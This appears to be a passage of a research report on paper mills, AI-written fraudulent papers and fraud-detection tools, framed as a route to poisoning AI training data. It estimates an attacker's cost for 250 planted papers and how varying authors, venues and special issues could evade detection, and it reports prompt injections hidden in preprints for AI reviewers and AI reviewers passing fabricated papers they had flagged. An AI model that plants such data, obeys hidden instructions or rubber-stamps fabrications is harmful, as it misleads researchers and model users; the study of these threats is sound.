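Language models have made manuscripts cheap to produce. Brian Perron, who teaches social work at the University of Michigan and has written about paper mills, told Retraction Watch that mills are probably using AI to write the papers while still managing the publication process themselves. If so, customers now pay mainly for acceptance by a journal, and AI does less to lower that cost. The few price series in *BuyTheBy* don't follow the cost of writing closely. One mill's price for first authorship of a textbook fell by more than half between June and December 2022, mostly before ChatGPT's release on November 30. Its prices for IEEE conference papers rose twice within a month in mid-2024, when chatbots were already widely available.

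Public health datasets make papers even easier to produce, because the author doesn't have to invent data. The US National Health and Nutrition Examination Survey (NHANES) publishes health records and test results for thousands of Americans. An author can choose one factor and one disease, run a standard test for an association between them, and put the result into a template. In *Explosion of formulaic research articles* (2025), Suchak, Spick and colleagues found an average of four such papers a year from 2014 to 2021, and 190 in roughly the first nine months of 2024. The timing suggests that AI helped, but doesn't prove that it did or that mills were responsible.

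These papers could be more useful to a poisoner than invented experiments. At the usual threshold for statistical significance, about one in 20 tests of unrelated factors will show an association by chance. Someone who ran enough tests could publish only the results that supported a chosen conclusion. Every number would be genuine, and anyone who repeated the analysis would get the same result.

AI can also invent the authors. In *The Ghost Couple*, Brzozowski and Chung (2026) asked models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google to make up experts and found that the models kept choosing the same names. Claude Sonnet 4 used "Elena Vasquez" in 66% of its answers, and Gemini 2.5 Flash used "Aris Thorne" in up to 93%. Brzozowski and Chung then searched academic databases for these names.

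Brzozowski and Chung traced two invented journals in the results to Zenodo, an open repository run by the physics laboratory CERN. Zenodo gives each upload a DOI, the permanent identifier that publishers use for papers, and anyone with a free account can get one (Maiberg, 2026, *The AI ‘Ghosts’ Contaminating Academic Publishing*). Brzozowski and Chung found 1,655 records attributed to the two journals. The stated publication dates ran from 2020 to 2023, but the registration system's timestamps showed that nearly all were uploaded in March and April 2026, at about 25 a day. The most frequent author was Elena Vasquez, with 77 papers, even though the researchers had searched by journal title and not by her name.

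People usually buy papers to get promoted, a motive that doesn't apply to invented authors. Abalkina told Horizons that mills use false identities as reviewers and editors, and to cite the work of paying customers. The Zenodo papers cite real research, which would fit the sale of citations, but Brzozowski and Chung did not establish who uploaded them or why. *Citation Farming on ResearchGate* (2026) describes similar activity on that academic networking site, where a group of profiles has posted several papers a month since 2022, mostly preprints with co-authors who don't appear to exist.

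By May 2026 these uploads had shown little effect. The academic search engine Semantic Scholar had indexed none of the 1,655, and they did not yet appear in the citation counts of the papers they cited. But in two months one automated process produced more than six times the 250 documents that can be enough to plant a backdoor.

### The price of 250 papers

That number offers a convenient size for comparing costs, though shifting a model's belief may take more papers than planting a backdoor. The estimate below assumes that:

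- the attacker pays the mill what it would have earned by selling every author position
- a journal paper has five positions at *BuyTheBy*'s median prices
- an IEEE conference paper has six positions at $75 each, roughly midway between the $64 and $87 that one Facebook advert asked for the fifth and first positions
- the mill's price covers publication fees and rejected manuscripts, with no surcharge for a conclusion of the attacker's choosing
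- preprints cost nothing to post and $1 each in computing
- someone paid $50 an hour may spend an hour checking each preprint.

| Route | Cost per paper | Cost of 250 papers |
|---|---|---|
| Journal papers through a mill | $3,014 | About $750,000 |
| IEEE conference papers through a mill | $450 | About $110,000 |
| Preprints, each checked for an hour | $51 | About $13,000 |
| Preprints, unchecked | $1 | $250 |

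Mill papers therefore cost roughly 10 to 60 times as much as preprints that a person has checked, and hundreds or thousands of times as much as unchecked ones. A large company could afford even the most expensive route. Ignoring inflation, what the Tobacco Institute paid Gori for one paper in 1991 would buy about ten mill papers at these prices.

The assumption about rejected manuscripts matters most. If the attacker had to pay for every attempt and only 47% succeeded, as in the IEEE study, the conference papers would cost about $240,000. At the 13% match rate that Nature's journalists found, the journal papers would cost nearly $6 million, though this is close to a worst case because many of the unmatched papers may have appeared under other titles. The attacker could reduce the cost of the journal papers to about $200,000 by buying only the first-author position and letting the mill sell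 the other positions to its usual customers. An attacker who already had manuscripts could also try to bribe editors directly, which at $3,000 a paper would cost $750,000, the same as the first row.

The extra money buys peer-reviewed status and a place in Scopus or Web of Science, which adverts in *BuyTheBy* mention far more often than they name a particular publisher. Mill customers need these for their careers, but an attacker needs them only if they make a paper more likely to enter a training corpus or to influence a system that retrieves it. Osmanovic Thunström's two bixonimania preprints had neither and still changed chatbots' answers.

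### From scattered papers to a single claim

Mills have placed thousands of false papers, but this doesn't show that they can steer a model, because their customers rarely care what a paper concludes. Both buyer and seller are safer if nobody reads the paper closely. The adverts that Abalkina and colleagues collected covered subjects including soil fertility, traffic management and industrial automation, so the papers matched to them would not together support any one claim. None of the 14 types of product in *BuyTheBy* lets the customer choose a paper's finding.

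But mills cluster in certain fields. Richardson and colleagues compared closely related areas of RNA biology and found that retraction rates peaked at around 4% for papers on microRNAs and cancer, against about 0.1% for the gene-editing tool CRISPR-Cas9. The Australian scientist Jennifer Byrne closed her cancer laboratory in 2017 because the genes she had studied for two decades had become a subject for fake papers. Papers in such a field may each be about a different molecule, but nearly all of them report that their molecule matters in cancer. A model that learned from enough of them might consistently overrate molecules of this kind, even though nobody had intended that.

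A single false paper can also mislead people who act on it. At Wayne State University in Detroit, Frank Cackowski and Steven Zielske ran experiments based on a 2018 paper that linked a little-known molecule, SNHG1, to a process they were studying in prostate cancer. They found no such link, and the journal later retracted the paper for falsified data. A model learning from text can't run experiments, so it can only check the claim against other papers.

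An attacker would need many papers that agreed on one specific claim, which would make them easier to detect. The nearest precedent in size is a mill called the Pharmakon Neuroscience Research Network, which placed 120 fake papers in 56 journals over ten years before a preprint exposed it, according to JMIR. Publishing 250 papers in one year would require about 20 times that rate, on a much narrower subject. For a well-studied chemical such as glyphosate, with 6,000 or more studies, 250 papers would make up only about 4% of the literature. For a compound with 20 genuine studies, they would make up over 90%, but any specialist who searched for the compound would notice the sudden increase.

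Cheap uploads are especially easy to trace as a group. Brzozowski and Chung found all 1,655 Zenodo records by searching for two journal titles, and the false dates were visible in the registration data. To avoid detection, an attacker would have to vary the authors, venues and dates, and spread the papers over several years. That would remove much of the cost advantage of preprints and delay the effect, so the attack could miss the training run it was meant for.

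Mills can supply much of this variety, which may justify their higher price. The first version of the IEEE study identified 1,720 papers, with more than 6,500 authors at over 3,500 institutions in 55 countries. An attacker who let a mill sell the author positions would get hundreds of real names with no connection to the sponsor or to one another. More people would know about the scheme, since the mill's staff and perhaps some editors would have to handle an unusual order. The public adverts that exposed the IEEE papers could also expose these. But if the papers were exposed, investigators would find authors who had paid for publications to further their careers. That would look like ordinary authorship fraud, and journals could retract every paper without anyone asking who had chosen the conclusion.

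## How tools detect fraudulent papers

Most tools for detecting fraudulent papers look for traces of how a paper was made, such as paraphrased text or reused images, and hardly any test whether its findings are true. Looking for these traces works fairly well against paper mills, which reuse material because they have to produce papers quickly and cheaply. Planted claims are harder to find this way because a patient author can avoid leaving such traces.

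### Odd phrases

Paper mills that use software to disguise copied text leave behind tortured phrases, such as "fake neural organization" for "artificial neural network". In *Tortured phrases* (2021), Cabanac, Labbé and Magazinov found many of these substitutions in computer science papers and proposed searching the whole literature for them. Their 2022 paper, *The 'Problematic Paper Screener' automatically selects suspect publications for post-publication (re)assessment*, reported that they had used 276 such phrases to find 1,694 papers.

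The list now has more than 7,000 phrases. According to Cabanac, in *Problematic Paper Screener*, the screener compares it with about 130 million publications every week and has contributed to more than 1,000 retractions. It also catches variants, because a search can match words that merely appear close together. One odd phrase may be an accident, so the Problematic Paper Screener's *‘Tortured Phrases’ Detector* page lists only papers with at least five phrases, or with one that is unmistakable, such as "sign to clamor" for "signal to noise". Only 3% of the papers with any match meet that standard.

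People still have to check the screener's results. *From "Arbitrary Timberland" To "Skyline Charts"* (2025) predicts that the screener will flag it because it quotes many tortured phrases. Clausse, Cabanac and colleagues compared the screener with a new program that reads each article's text directly, in *Screening Articles for Tortured Phrases With a Regular Expressions–Based Detector*. Of the first 200 results they examined, 100 were papers in which both methods had correctly found listed phrases, 48 were false alarms caused by the way the database indexes and searches text, and 52 were misses, partly because the new program skips figures, tables and references.

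A list can contain only phrases that somebody has already noticed. *Detection of tortured phrases in scientific literature* (2024) used a language model to look for new ones. The model found 87% of the tortured phrases in a test set, but only 61% of its suggestions were right. A more serious problem is that mills no longer need paraphrasing software, because current language models write fluent text. *Artificial intelligence to enhance research integrity in evidence-based medicine* (Mo, Arora and colleagues, 2026) names such text as the main blind spot of tools that screen language.

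### A classifier for cancer papers

A classifier learns from examples which wording is typical of mill papers, so it doesn't need a list of phrases. In *Machine learning based screening of potential paper mill publications in cancer research* (BMJ, 2026), Scancar, Byrne and colleagues trained one on cancer papers. They suspected that mills write titles and abstracts from templates and change only the specialist terms. They used only the title and abstract of each paper, because full texts are often behind paywalls.

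The fraudulent examples were 2,202 cancer papers that Retraction Watch's database lists as retracted because of a paper mill. Scancar and colleagues paired them with 2,202 controls, papers they presumed to be genuine. Verifying thousands of papers was impractical, so they chose controls from countries and journals with few known mill papers. A third came from Sweden, Finland and Norway, another third from four leading journals, including Cell, and 28% were highly cited papers from Taiwan. The remaining 5% were from China and appeared in the same four journals. The researchers removed any control that had drawn criticism on PubPeer.

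They used 70% of these papers to train BERT, a fairly small language model, 17.5% to tune it, and the rest to test it. BERT estimated how likely each sentence in a paper's title and abstract was to come from a mill paper, and the average of these estimates was the paper's score. The team set the threshold for flagging a paper so that false alarms would be rare.

The model classified 91% of the 551 test papers correctly. It caught 239 of 276 mill papers (87%) and wrongly flagged 12 of 275 controls (4%). The team then tested it on 3,100 new controls and 3,094 suspected mill papers that image specialists had collected independently. It again caught 87% of the suspected mill papers, and it wrongly flagged 27 controls (0.9%). It also flagged about 72% of 873 papers in which earlier studies had found suspect cell lines or genetic sequences, although it had no information about those errors.

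Scancar and colleagues then ran the model on 2,647,471 cancer papers published between 1999 and 2024. It flagged 261,245 of them, or 9.87%. The yearly share rose from about 1% in the early 2000s to more than 15% in the early 2020s. In the top tenth of journals by impact factor, a measure of how often other papers cite a journal, the share passed 10% in 2022. The model flagged 36% of the papers from China and 2% of those from the United States. Gastric cancer had the highest share of any cancer type, at 22%.

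The trend is less certain than it looks. Most of the mill papers used for training appeared between 2013 and 2023, so the model may have missed older ones written to other templates. The number of flagged papers also fell slightly after 2022. Scancar and colleagues suggest that publishers may have begun to succeed against the mills, that PubMed had not yet listed all the recent papers, or that mills had switched to new templates once AI could write for them. If mills did change their templates, the model became less useful at a time when fraud was getting easier.

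### How many flags are right

An accuracy of 91% does not mean that 91% of flagged papers are fraudulent. That share also depends on how common fraud is among the papers a tool screens. Suppose a publisher receives 10,000 submissions, of which 200 are fraudulent, and uses a tool that catches 90% of the fraudulent ones and wrongly flags 5% of the rest:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
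| Fraudulent | 180 | 20 | 200 |
| Honest | 490 | 9,310 | 9,800 |
| Total | 670 | 9,330 | 10,000 |

Only 180 of the 670 flags, about 27%, are right. The tool has classified 95% of the submissions correctly, but a tool that never flagged anything would score 98%. In general,

share of flags that are right = s × p / (s × p + f × (1 − p))

where p is the share of papers that are fraudulent, s is the share of those that the tool catches, and f is the share of honest papers that it wrongly flags. When fraud is rare, f matters far more than s, because there are so many more honest papers to get wrong. Halving false alarms to 2.5% would raise the share of correct flags to 42%, whereas catching every fraudulent paper would raise it only to 29%.

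Scancar and colleagues calculated that if 10% of cancer papers came from paper mills, about 70% of their model's flags would be correct and nearly 80,000 flagged papers would be false alarms. With the lower false-alarm rate from their second test, more than 90% of the flags would be correct.

Both estimates assume that the model flags ordinary honest papers as often as it flagged the controls, which is doubtful. The controls came largely from elite journals and Nordic institutions, while most of the flagged papers came from China. Scancar and colleagues are somewhat reassured that 90% of the paper-mill papers the model missed had first authors in China, which suggests to them that it was not simply picking out writing from China.

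But half of the papers in the two tests were controls, and 47% of all the papers came from China. If few of the controls were Chinese, as in the training set, roughly nine in ten of the mill papers must have been Chinese. A model that missed papers at random would produce the same 90%. The tests therefore don't show how often the model flags an honest paper from an ordinary Chinese hospital.

A flag means that a paper's title and abstract resemble those of papers that publishers retracted as mill products. The paper may be a mill product too, a mill may have copied it, or its authors may have modeled it on mill papers. Scancar and colleagues can't tell which features BERT relied on, and they warn against treating a flag as an accusation. Their figures are much better evidence that templated papers have spread through cancer research than that any one paper is false.

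### Authors and citations

Other tools ignore the text and look at who wrote the paper. In *Fake publications in biomedical science* (2025), Sabel, Knaack and colleagues give a paper one point for each of four features:

- the corresponding author uses a private email address
- an author works at a hospital
- the country has had at least 20 retractions for mill papers
- the institution has published 200 papers or fewer.

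One team's scoring rule subtracts points for large institutions and for papers with more than 15 authors, and flags any paper that scores more than two points. The rule caught 94% of 400 known fakes and wrongly flagged 11.5% of 400 papers presumed genuine. A Chinese paper mill that had offered to pay Sabel, a journal editor, to publish its papers also sent him 98 examples of its work, and the team's indicators flagged 96 of them.

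Applied to 1,000 papers from 2023, the rule flagged 16.3%. Since it would flag 11.5% of papers even if all of them were honest, Sabel and colleagues corrected for false alarms. With q as the share of papers flagged, the corrected estimate is

p = (q − f) / (s − f) = (0.163 − 0.115) / (0.94 − 0.115) ≈ 0.058

They therefore estimated that 5.8% of biomedical papers, or about 108,000 a year, were fake, and that about two-thirds of the flags were wrong. Applying the same correction to the cancer classifier's 9.87% gives an estimate of 7% to 10%, depending on which of its false-alarm rates is used.

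Sabel and colleagues' estimate is fragile because q and f are so close. They measured f on papers from 2000 and 2010, when researchers from the listed countries may well have been a smaller share of authors. If the rule wrongly flagged 14% of honest papers in 2023, the estimate would fall to about 3%. The rule is also harsh on individuals. A doctor at a small hospital in India who uses Gmail gets four points before anyone has read the paper. Mo and colleagues warn that signals based on authors and institutions are especially likely to lead to unfair accusations.

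Connections between people can be more telling than the details of one author. Mills sell authorship to strangers, so a paper's authors may never have worked together, and mill papers often cite other mill papers. Software can map who has published with whom and who cites whom, then look for unusual groups. One of the screener's other detectors, "Feet of Clay", finds papers that cite retracted ones. However, honest researchers also start new collaborations and unknowingly cite fraudulent papers.

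### Images

Image checkers such as Imagetwin compare the pictures in a paper with one another and with a database of published images to find matching areas, which a person then checks. The American Society for Microbiology confirms a match by laying one image over the other in Photoshop and subtracting the colours, which leaves solid black where the two are identical.

*ASM incorporates Imagetwin to address image duplication and preserve scientific accuracy* (Chaturvedi, Hibbard and colleagues, 2025) reports that ASM screened 2,627 accepted manuscripts with Imagetwin in one year and found duplicated images in 248 (9.4%). Most were mistakes, such as a placeholder nobody had replaced, and ASM withdrew its acceptance of only six papers. Only about 5% of the duplications involved images from earlier publications. Imagetwin couldn't find problems in graphs or line drawings.

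Results were very different in a field with signs of widespread fraud. *High prevalence of articles with image-related problems in animal studies* (Aquarius, van de Voort and colleagues, 2025) began as a review of treatments for brain injury after a type of stroke. The reviewers became suspicious because hundreds of compounds seemed to work in animals, but none had worked in patients. Using Imagetwin and checking by eye, they found problems in 243 of 608 papers (40%), nearly all involving images. In 133 papers, images overlapped with those in a different paper. This is stronger evidence of fraud than a duplicate within one paper, because independent groups are unlikely to end up with the same picture by accident.

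Imagetwin's database had about 75 million images by then, but the team expected gaps in it, so they also had the company compare the images in all their papers with one another. A new AI-generated image would match nothing in either comparison. Times Higher Education's *New tools help detect fraudulent images in scientific papers* quotes Elisabeth Bik, a microbiologist known for finding duplicated images, as saying she is "very worried" about AI-made photos and data.

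Detectors of AI-generated scientific figures have performed poorly so far. *SciFigDetect* (Hu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested nine detectors on scientific figures made by models from Google and OpenAI. Each detector caught between 0.2% and 15% of them. Training detectors on scientific figures helped, but only for figures from the generator used in training. One detector trained on figures from Google's model recognised 97.6% of that model's figures but only 28.4% of those from OpenAI's model.

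*AI detectors are poor western blot classifiers* (Gosselin, 2025) tested three free detectors on western blots, images in which dark bands show that a protein is present. The best detector flagged 46 of 48 blots made with ChatGPT in 2024, but it also flagged 22 of 48 genuine ones. The table applies the formula for correct flags to this detector and to the tools for screening papers.

| Tool | Fakes caught | Genuine items flagged | Correct flags if 2% are fake | Correct flags if 10% are fake |
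|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scancar and colleagues, first test | 87% | 4.4% | 29% | 69% |
| Scancar and colleagues, second test | 87% | 0.9% | 67% | 92% |
| Sabel and colleagues | 94% | 11.5% | 14% | 48% |
| Gosselin's best detector | 96% | 46% | 4% | 19% |

The detector that caught the largest share of fakes is the least useful of these. If 2% of blots were made by AI, an editor would have to investigate about 24 flagged blots to find one fake.

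### References

Language models sometimes invent references, and software can check whether a cited paper exists. Topaz and colleagues did this for about 2.5 million biomedical papers in *Fabricated citations* (2026), a letter to The Lancet. They looked up each reference by its PubMed number, compared its details with the PubMed record, and used AI to separate fabrications from formatting differences such as shortened titles. Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) reports that the share of papers with fabricated references rose from one in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 458 in 2025, and one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026.

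The audit found 4,046 probable fabrications among 97.1 million references, according to CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers*. The audit excluded the 23% of references that had no PubMed number. A nonexistent paper has no such number of its own, so the true total could be considerably higher.

Looser methods have the opposite problem of flagging real references. *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (2026) rechecked 9,012 references in 50 survey papers about AI. The software failed to verify 367 of them, but manual checks found only 13 in the whole set that were wholly or partly invented, about a hundredth of the rate reported earlier. Many of the others were real blog posts, theses and technical reports that the databases didn't list. *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (2026), another large audit, allowed for such mismatches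 by counting only the rise in unmatched references since language models came into use. This gives a fairer total but can't show which references are fake.

An invented reference is good evidence that nobody checked the paper carefully, but a paper without one could still be fraudulent, since anyone can cite real papers. *Citation integrity in the AI era* distinguishes between checking that a source exists, that its details are correct, and that it supports the claim. Software can do most of the first two checks, but a person still has to judge whether the source supports the claim. A false paper that misrepresents real sources would therefore pass the automatic checks.

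### Numbers

Statistical checks come closest to testing the findings themselves. The GRIM test checks whether a reported average is arithmetically possible. If 20 people each give a whole-number rating, their total must be a whole number, so the average must be a multiple of 1/20, or 0.05. A reported average of 3.47 can't be right, because it would need a total of 69.4. The test works only on small samples, because with more than 100 people, some whole-number total will fit any average given to two decimal places.

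Statcheck recalculates p-values from the test results printed beside them, and SPRITE tries to reconstruct a dataset that would give the reported summary figures. For trials that assign patients to groups at random, the Carlisle method checks whether the groups differed at the start by about as much as chance would produce, because people who invent data often make the groups too similar. Mo and colleagues report that, in a set of 5,087 trials, the method flagged about 1.6% of the unretracted ones. It also singled out three authors who each had several retracted trials.

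Statcheck, GRIM and SPRITE find careless invention and honest mistakes, but they will find nothing wrong if someone generates plausible patient records and analyses them correctly. Having the original data helps a great deal. Editors of the journal Anaesthesia examined patient-level data from 153 submitted trials and found false data in 44% of them.

Selective reporting of real data is even harder to detect. If the researchers registered their plan in advance, an editor can compare it with the paper. The COMPare project did this by hand for 67 trials in five leading medical journals and found an average of 5.4 reported outcomes per trial that were not in the plan and not disclosed as additions. But the formulaic studies that paper mills can produce from public health surveys usually have no registered plan to check against.

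### AI-written text

The most obvious sign of AI writing is conversational wording from a chatbot's reply that an author pasted into a paper by mistake. Glynn (2024) analysed 768 published examples of suspected undeclared AI use, most of them recognisable from such wording. The Problematic Paper Screener also searches for it. This method produces few false alarms, but it finds only papers that weren't proofread carefully.

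Statistical signs of AI writing fade once people know about them. In *Human-LLM Coevolution*, Geng and Trotta found that "delve", a word ChatGPT overused, became much less common in preprint abstracts soon after researchers pointed it out in early 2024. Less conspicuous words that ChatGPT also favours, such as "significant", kept becoming more common. *The Challenges of Scientific Publishing* explains that publishers keep the details of their screening tools secret to stop people from adapting to them. This secrecy also prevents outsiders from measuring how often the tools are wrong.

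Even a perfect detector of AI text would be a poor detector of fraud. It would flag papers by many honest researchers who use a chatbot to improve their English, and it would miss the part of the glyphosate review that Monsanto's employees wrote, because they didn't use one.

### A campaign written afresh

A classifier can only learn from fraud that somebody has caught. Journals take an average of 34 months to retract a paper, according to Mo and colleagues, so training examples are usually about three years old. Scancar and colleagues accept that their model will probably miss kinds of mill paper that were not in its training set. The loss can be large, as with the image detector that fell from 97.6% to 28.4% when the generator changed.

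A sponsor who commissioned new papers on one subject, with new text, images and data, might therefore avoid most of these tools. But the papers would still have to support the same claim, which creates a pattern that is visible only across the whole group. Aquarius and colleagues noticed such a pattern before examining any images, because they found it hard to believe that so many treatments had succeeded in one small field. Software that extracts claims to build knowledge graphs could count the papers supporting each claim and report sudden increases.

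A sudden increase in papers that agree is weak evidence of fraud by itself, since real discoveries also produce one. The evidence is stronger if the authors have no earlier work in the field, or if independent laboratories can't reproduce the result. Timing can also help, as registration timestamps did with the falsely dated papers on Zenodo.

The data may be the hardest part of a fraudulent paper to vary. Numbers generated by the same process tend to be similar, and Aquarius and colleagues found two papers with the same values in their tables. If the papers all use one public survey, anyone can rerun the analysis with other reasonable choices and check whether the result holds.

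Checking papers as a group also makes weak tools more useful. A tool that wrongly flags 5% of honest papers should flag about one in 20 on any subject. If it flagged ten out of 20 on one little-known compound, chance would be very unlikely to explain the result, though honest papers on the same compound may share wording that triggers the tool. Somebody would first have to collect the 20 papers, which may be spread over 20 journals, each of which has handled only one.

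## What publishers' screening, peer review and retraction catch and miss

Publishers see manuscripts before anyone else does, and a large publisher can compare each one with millions of others, so publishers have the best chance of noticing that 20 papers belong together. Springer Nature reports on its *Research Integrity* page that it received over 3.1 million submissions in 2025 and published 539,000 articles, about 17% as many. Frontiers reports on its *Research integrity* page that it rejects around 45% of manuscripts before peer review.

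These figures come from the publishers themselves, and they don't show how well screening catches fraud. Most rejections are for ordinary reasons, such as a weak result or a subject that doesn't fit the journal, and both figures include those along with suspected fraud.

### From submission to publication

At Springer Nature, software first checks a manuscript for problems such as duplicate submission, irrelevant or retracted references and odd phrases, and a person confirms the decision. Editorial staff look at the figures, ethics statements and funding information. An editor, often one of the 180,000 outside academics who work with the company's journals, then judges whether the paper is new and suits the journal, and looks for plagiarism and manipulated images. Papers that pass go to reviewers, and the editor makes the final decision.

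*Safeguarding Scholarly Communication* (2026), a report commissioned by the publishers' trade association STM, describes checks that some publishers make after an editor decides to accept a paper but before the authors are told. Staff look at whether the reviews were substantive and what the authors changed during revision. After noticing a surge of weak papers that all used the same type of public dataset, one publisher set validation requirements for such work, and it now rejects papers that don't meet them without sending them to peer review. That rule would hinder anyone mass-producing formulaic studies from public health surveys. The report draws on interviews with 18 experts at 13 organisations, so it is a good guide to what publishers do, but it offers little evidence of how often their checks work.

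Peer reviewers are a weaker check on fraud than their reputation suggests. GIJN notes that they are volunteers who typically assume the research is real, so they don't look for fraud. Adrian Barnett, who studies research integrity at Queensland University of Technology, found that researchers had used three dubious datasets from the sharing site Kaggle in 135 published papers. "Unfortunately, a lot of journals don't ask questions," he says in *Fake papers, flawed research and AI* (Kovac, 2026).

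Peer reviews can also be fake. "Review mills" send the same report to many journals, often to gain citations for a paying customer. Information Today's *New IOP Publishing tool detects duplicate peer reviews* describes software that the publisher built to find the copies.

Journals also don't always enforce their own rules on editors. Retraction Watch's *Thousands of research studies violate journal policies on collaborations* (2026) reports on a tool that searches publication records for past collaborations between a paper's authors and the editor who handled it. The tool found more than 10,000 papers from two publishers that broke the journals' policies. Most of these papers may be sound, since scientists in a small field often know each other, but the publishers could have found the conflicts in existing records.

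A rejected manuscript doesn't disappear, because its authors can send it somewhere else. If each journal rejects it with probability r, and the decisions are independent, then

P(at least one of n journals accepts) = 1 − rⁿ

With a rejection rate of r = 0.83, roughly Springer Nature's overall rate for 2025, the chance of acceptance is about 61% after five journals and 84% after ten. Real decisions aren't independent. An obvious fake may fail everywhere, while a paper mill that tries an easier journal after each rejection will do better than the formula implies. A single publisher's rejection rate is a poor guide to whether a persistent author will eventually get a paper published.

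### The STM Integrity Hub

Publishers can reduce this problem by sharing information. STM launched its Integrity Hub in 2022 so they could screen manuscripts with a common set of detection tools and find papers submitted to several journals at once, even journals from different publishers. The Scholarly Kitchen's *The Research Integrity Hub* (2024) gives an early figure for the hub's use, and STM (2025) and STM (2026) give later ones.

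| Date | Publishers using the Hub | Manuscripts screened per month | Suspected mill papers intercepted per month | Share intercepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | No figure | Over 20,000 | No figure | No figure |
| September 2025 | Over 35 | 125,000 | About 1,000 | 0.8% |
| June 2026 | Over 50 | 200,000 | About 1,000 | 0.5% |

The Hub screened 60% more manuscripts in June 2026 than nine months earlier, and went from 15 detection tools to 20, but the reported number of interceptions stayed the same. The newer members may receive fewer paper-mill manuscripts, or mills may have learned to avoid publishers that use the Hub. The number may also be out of date, since the June 2026 fact sheet still gives September 2025 as the date of its data. The figure is uncertain in any case, since AIP Publishing says it is based on participating publishers' own estimates.

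A thousand a month also looks low compared with estimates of fraud. Adam Day of Clear Skies, whose software is one of the Hub's tools, told Chemistry World that around one in 50 papers has patterns that suggest a paper mill. At that rate, 4,000 of the 200,000 manuscripts would be suspect, four times as many as the Hub intercepts. The rate is probably higher among submissions than among published papers. GIJN cites an analysis of 53,000 submissions to six publishers in which between 2% and 46% were suspect, depending on the journal. But editors will have rejected some of the fakes the Hub missed for being bad papers.

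The Hub also covers only part of the literature. It screens 200,000 manuscripts a month, or 2.4 million a year, fewer than Springer Nature alone receives. Authors worldwide published 6.3 million articles, reviews and conference papers in 2025, according to STM, and most manuscripts are never published.

HighWire Press' *Integrity at Scale* summarises an investigation that linked 1,517 published papers in 380 journals to a paper mill called Tanu.pro. Springer reported receiving 8,432 submissions tied to the same mill. If all 1,517 papers had appeared in Springer's journals, it would have published about 18% of the mill's submissions. The share would be lower if some of the 380 journals belong to other publishers, but any papers the investigators missed would raise it. Springer therefore probably stopped most of the submissions, but the mill still published about six times the 250 papers used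 earlier to estimate an attacker's costs.

### How mills got into Hindawi's journals

The worst failure on record involved guest editors at Hindawi, which Wiley, a large American publisher, bought in 2021. Hindawi's journals were open access, so anyone could read them free, and authors paid a fee for each published article. The journals put out many special issues, collections of papers on one theme that a guest editor assembles. A guest editor typically invites papers, picks the reviewers and decides or recommends what to accept, so a mill that corrupts one guest editor can get dozens of papers published. UKSG's *Correcting the record* lists guest editing among the routes that mills regularly use, along with rings of reviewers who approve each other's work.

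Hindawi's investigators found editors and reviewers cooperating in this way across its special issues. Chemistry World reports that the company retracted more than 8,000 articles in 2023. Retraction Watch's database has roughly 61,000 retractions of all kinds for 2010 to 2025, according to Daily Baltic's *Paper mills may influence what AI systems tell users* (2026), and Hindawi's 2023 retractions equal about 13% of that total.

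Wiley stopped publishing special issues in Hindawi's journals for about three months from October 2022, and later dropped the Hindawi name. Straive's *Research Integrity Monitoring Is Publishing’s New Infrastructure* puts the resulting fall in revenue at $18 million in a single quarter compared with a year earlier. Before the scandal, publishers had a financial incentive to be lenient. A journal that charges authors can lose thousands of dollars in fees by rejecting a manuscript, and GIJN suggests that some publishers pick reviewers who are likely to say yes.

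Special issues would suit someone planting a claim even better than they suit a paper mill. Twenty papers that agree about one little-known compound look suspicious if they appear in an ordinary journal within a few months, but they look normal in a special issue on that compound, where papers are supposed to share a subject. They also share an editor, though, so if the editor is exposed, the publisher can find and retract them all together.

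### AI reviewers

Some reviewers already hand manuscripts to chatbots, which is why a few authors hid instructions to AI in their preprints. Jiang, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *BadScientist*, tested what would happen if AI did all the reviewing. They had GPT-5 write machine learning papers reporting results from experiments that were never run. For each topic, it wrote four papers using each of six ways of presenting the work, without feedback from the reviewers or hidden instructions.

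Three OpenAI models (o3, o4-mini and GPT-4.1) then scored each paper, and their average score decided whether it was accepted. To find a realistic pass mark, Jiang and colleagues first ran the panel on 200 real submissions to ICLR, a leading machine learning conference that accepted 31.7% of papers in 2025. A pass mark of 7 produced the acceptance rate closest to that figure. They also used a lower mark of 6.67, above which human reviewers had accepted at least half of the real papers.

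The panel accepted 32% to 67% of the fabricated papers at the stricter mark and 49% to 82% at the lower one, depending on how the system presented them. The fabricated papers did at least as well as real ones, and in most versions much better. Only one point from one of the three reviewers separates the two marks, so many of the fabricated papers scored close to the cutoff.

Jiang and colleagues presented the published version at the ACL computational linguistics conference in July 2026. Its abstract in the conference archive gives a top acceptance rate of 18%, which is probably a mistake for 82%, because the lowest rate in the detailed results is 32%.

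The panel often accepted papers that its reviewers had flagged. At least one reviewer raised an integrity concern about 31% to 52% of the fabricated papers, and nearly all the concerns came from o3. But o3 gave a passing score to between 26% and 52% of the papers it flagged. When the researchers told the reviewers to look for fabrication as part of the review, the share of papers flagged rose from 57% to 86%, and the acceptance rate also rose, from 28% to 44%. A venue that used such reviewers would need to have a person check each flagged paper before it could pass, as Jiang and colleagues recommend.

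They also tested directly whether the three models could tell 50 fabricated papers from 50 real ones. Accuracy ranged from 45% to 67% across the models and two sets of instructions, compared with 50% for guessing. The most accurate combination of model and instructions caught 82% of the fabricated papers but wrongly flagged 45% of the real ones. At those rates, if 2% of submissions were fabricated, only about 4% of the flagged papers would be.

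These models are well behind the current ones, and the reviewers couldn't run code or search the literature, so the acceptance rates may not hold today. But Dycke and Gurevych (2026) found a similar problem in *Automatic Reviewers Fail to Detect Faulty Reasoning in Research Papers*. They compared automatic reviews of papers with and without planted flaws in their logic, such as conclusions that the results don't support. The flaws made no significant difference to the reviews. Neither study tested human reviewers on the same papers, so they don't show how much worse automatic reviewers are.

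Publishers mostly promise to keep people in charge. On November 12, 2026, more than 100 university presses in 26 countries signed a charter promising this, according to *AI Content Peer Review Strained as 100+ Publishers Act* (Blake, 2026).

### Preprint servers, conferences and hijacked journals

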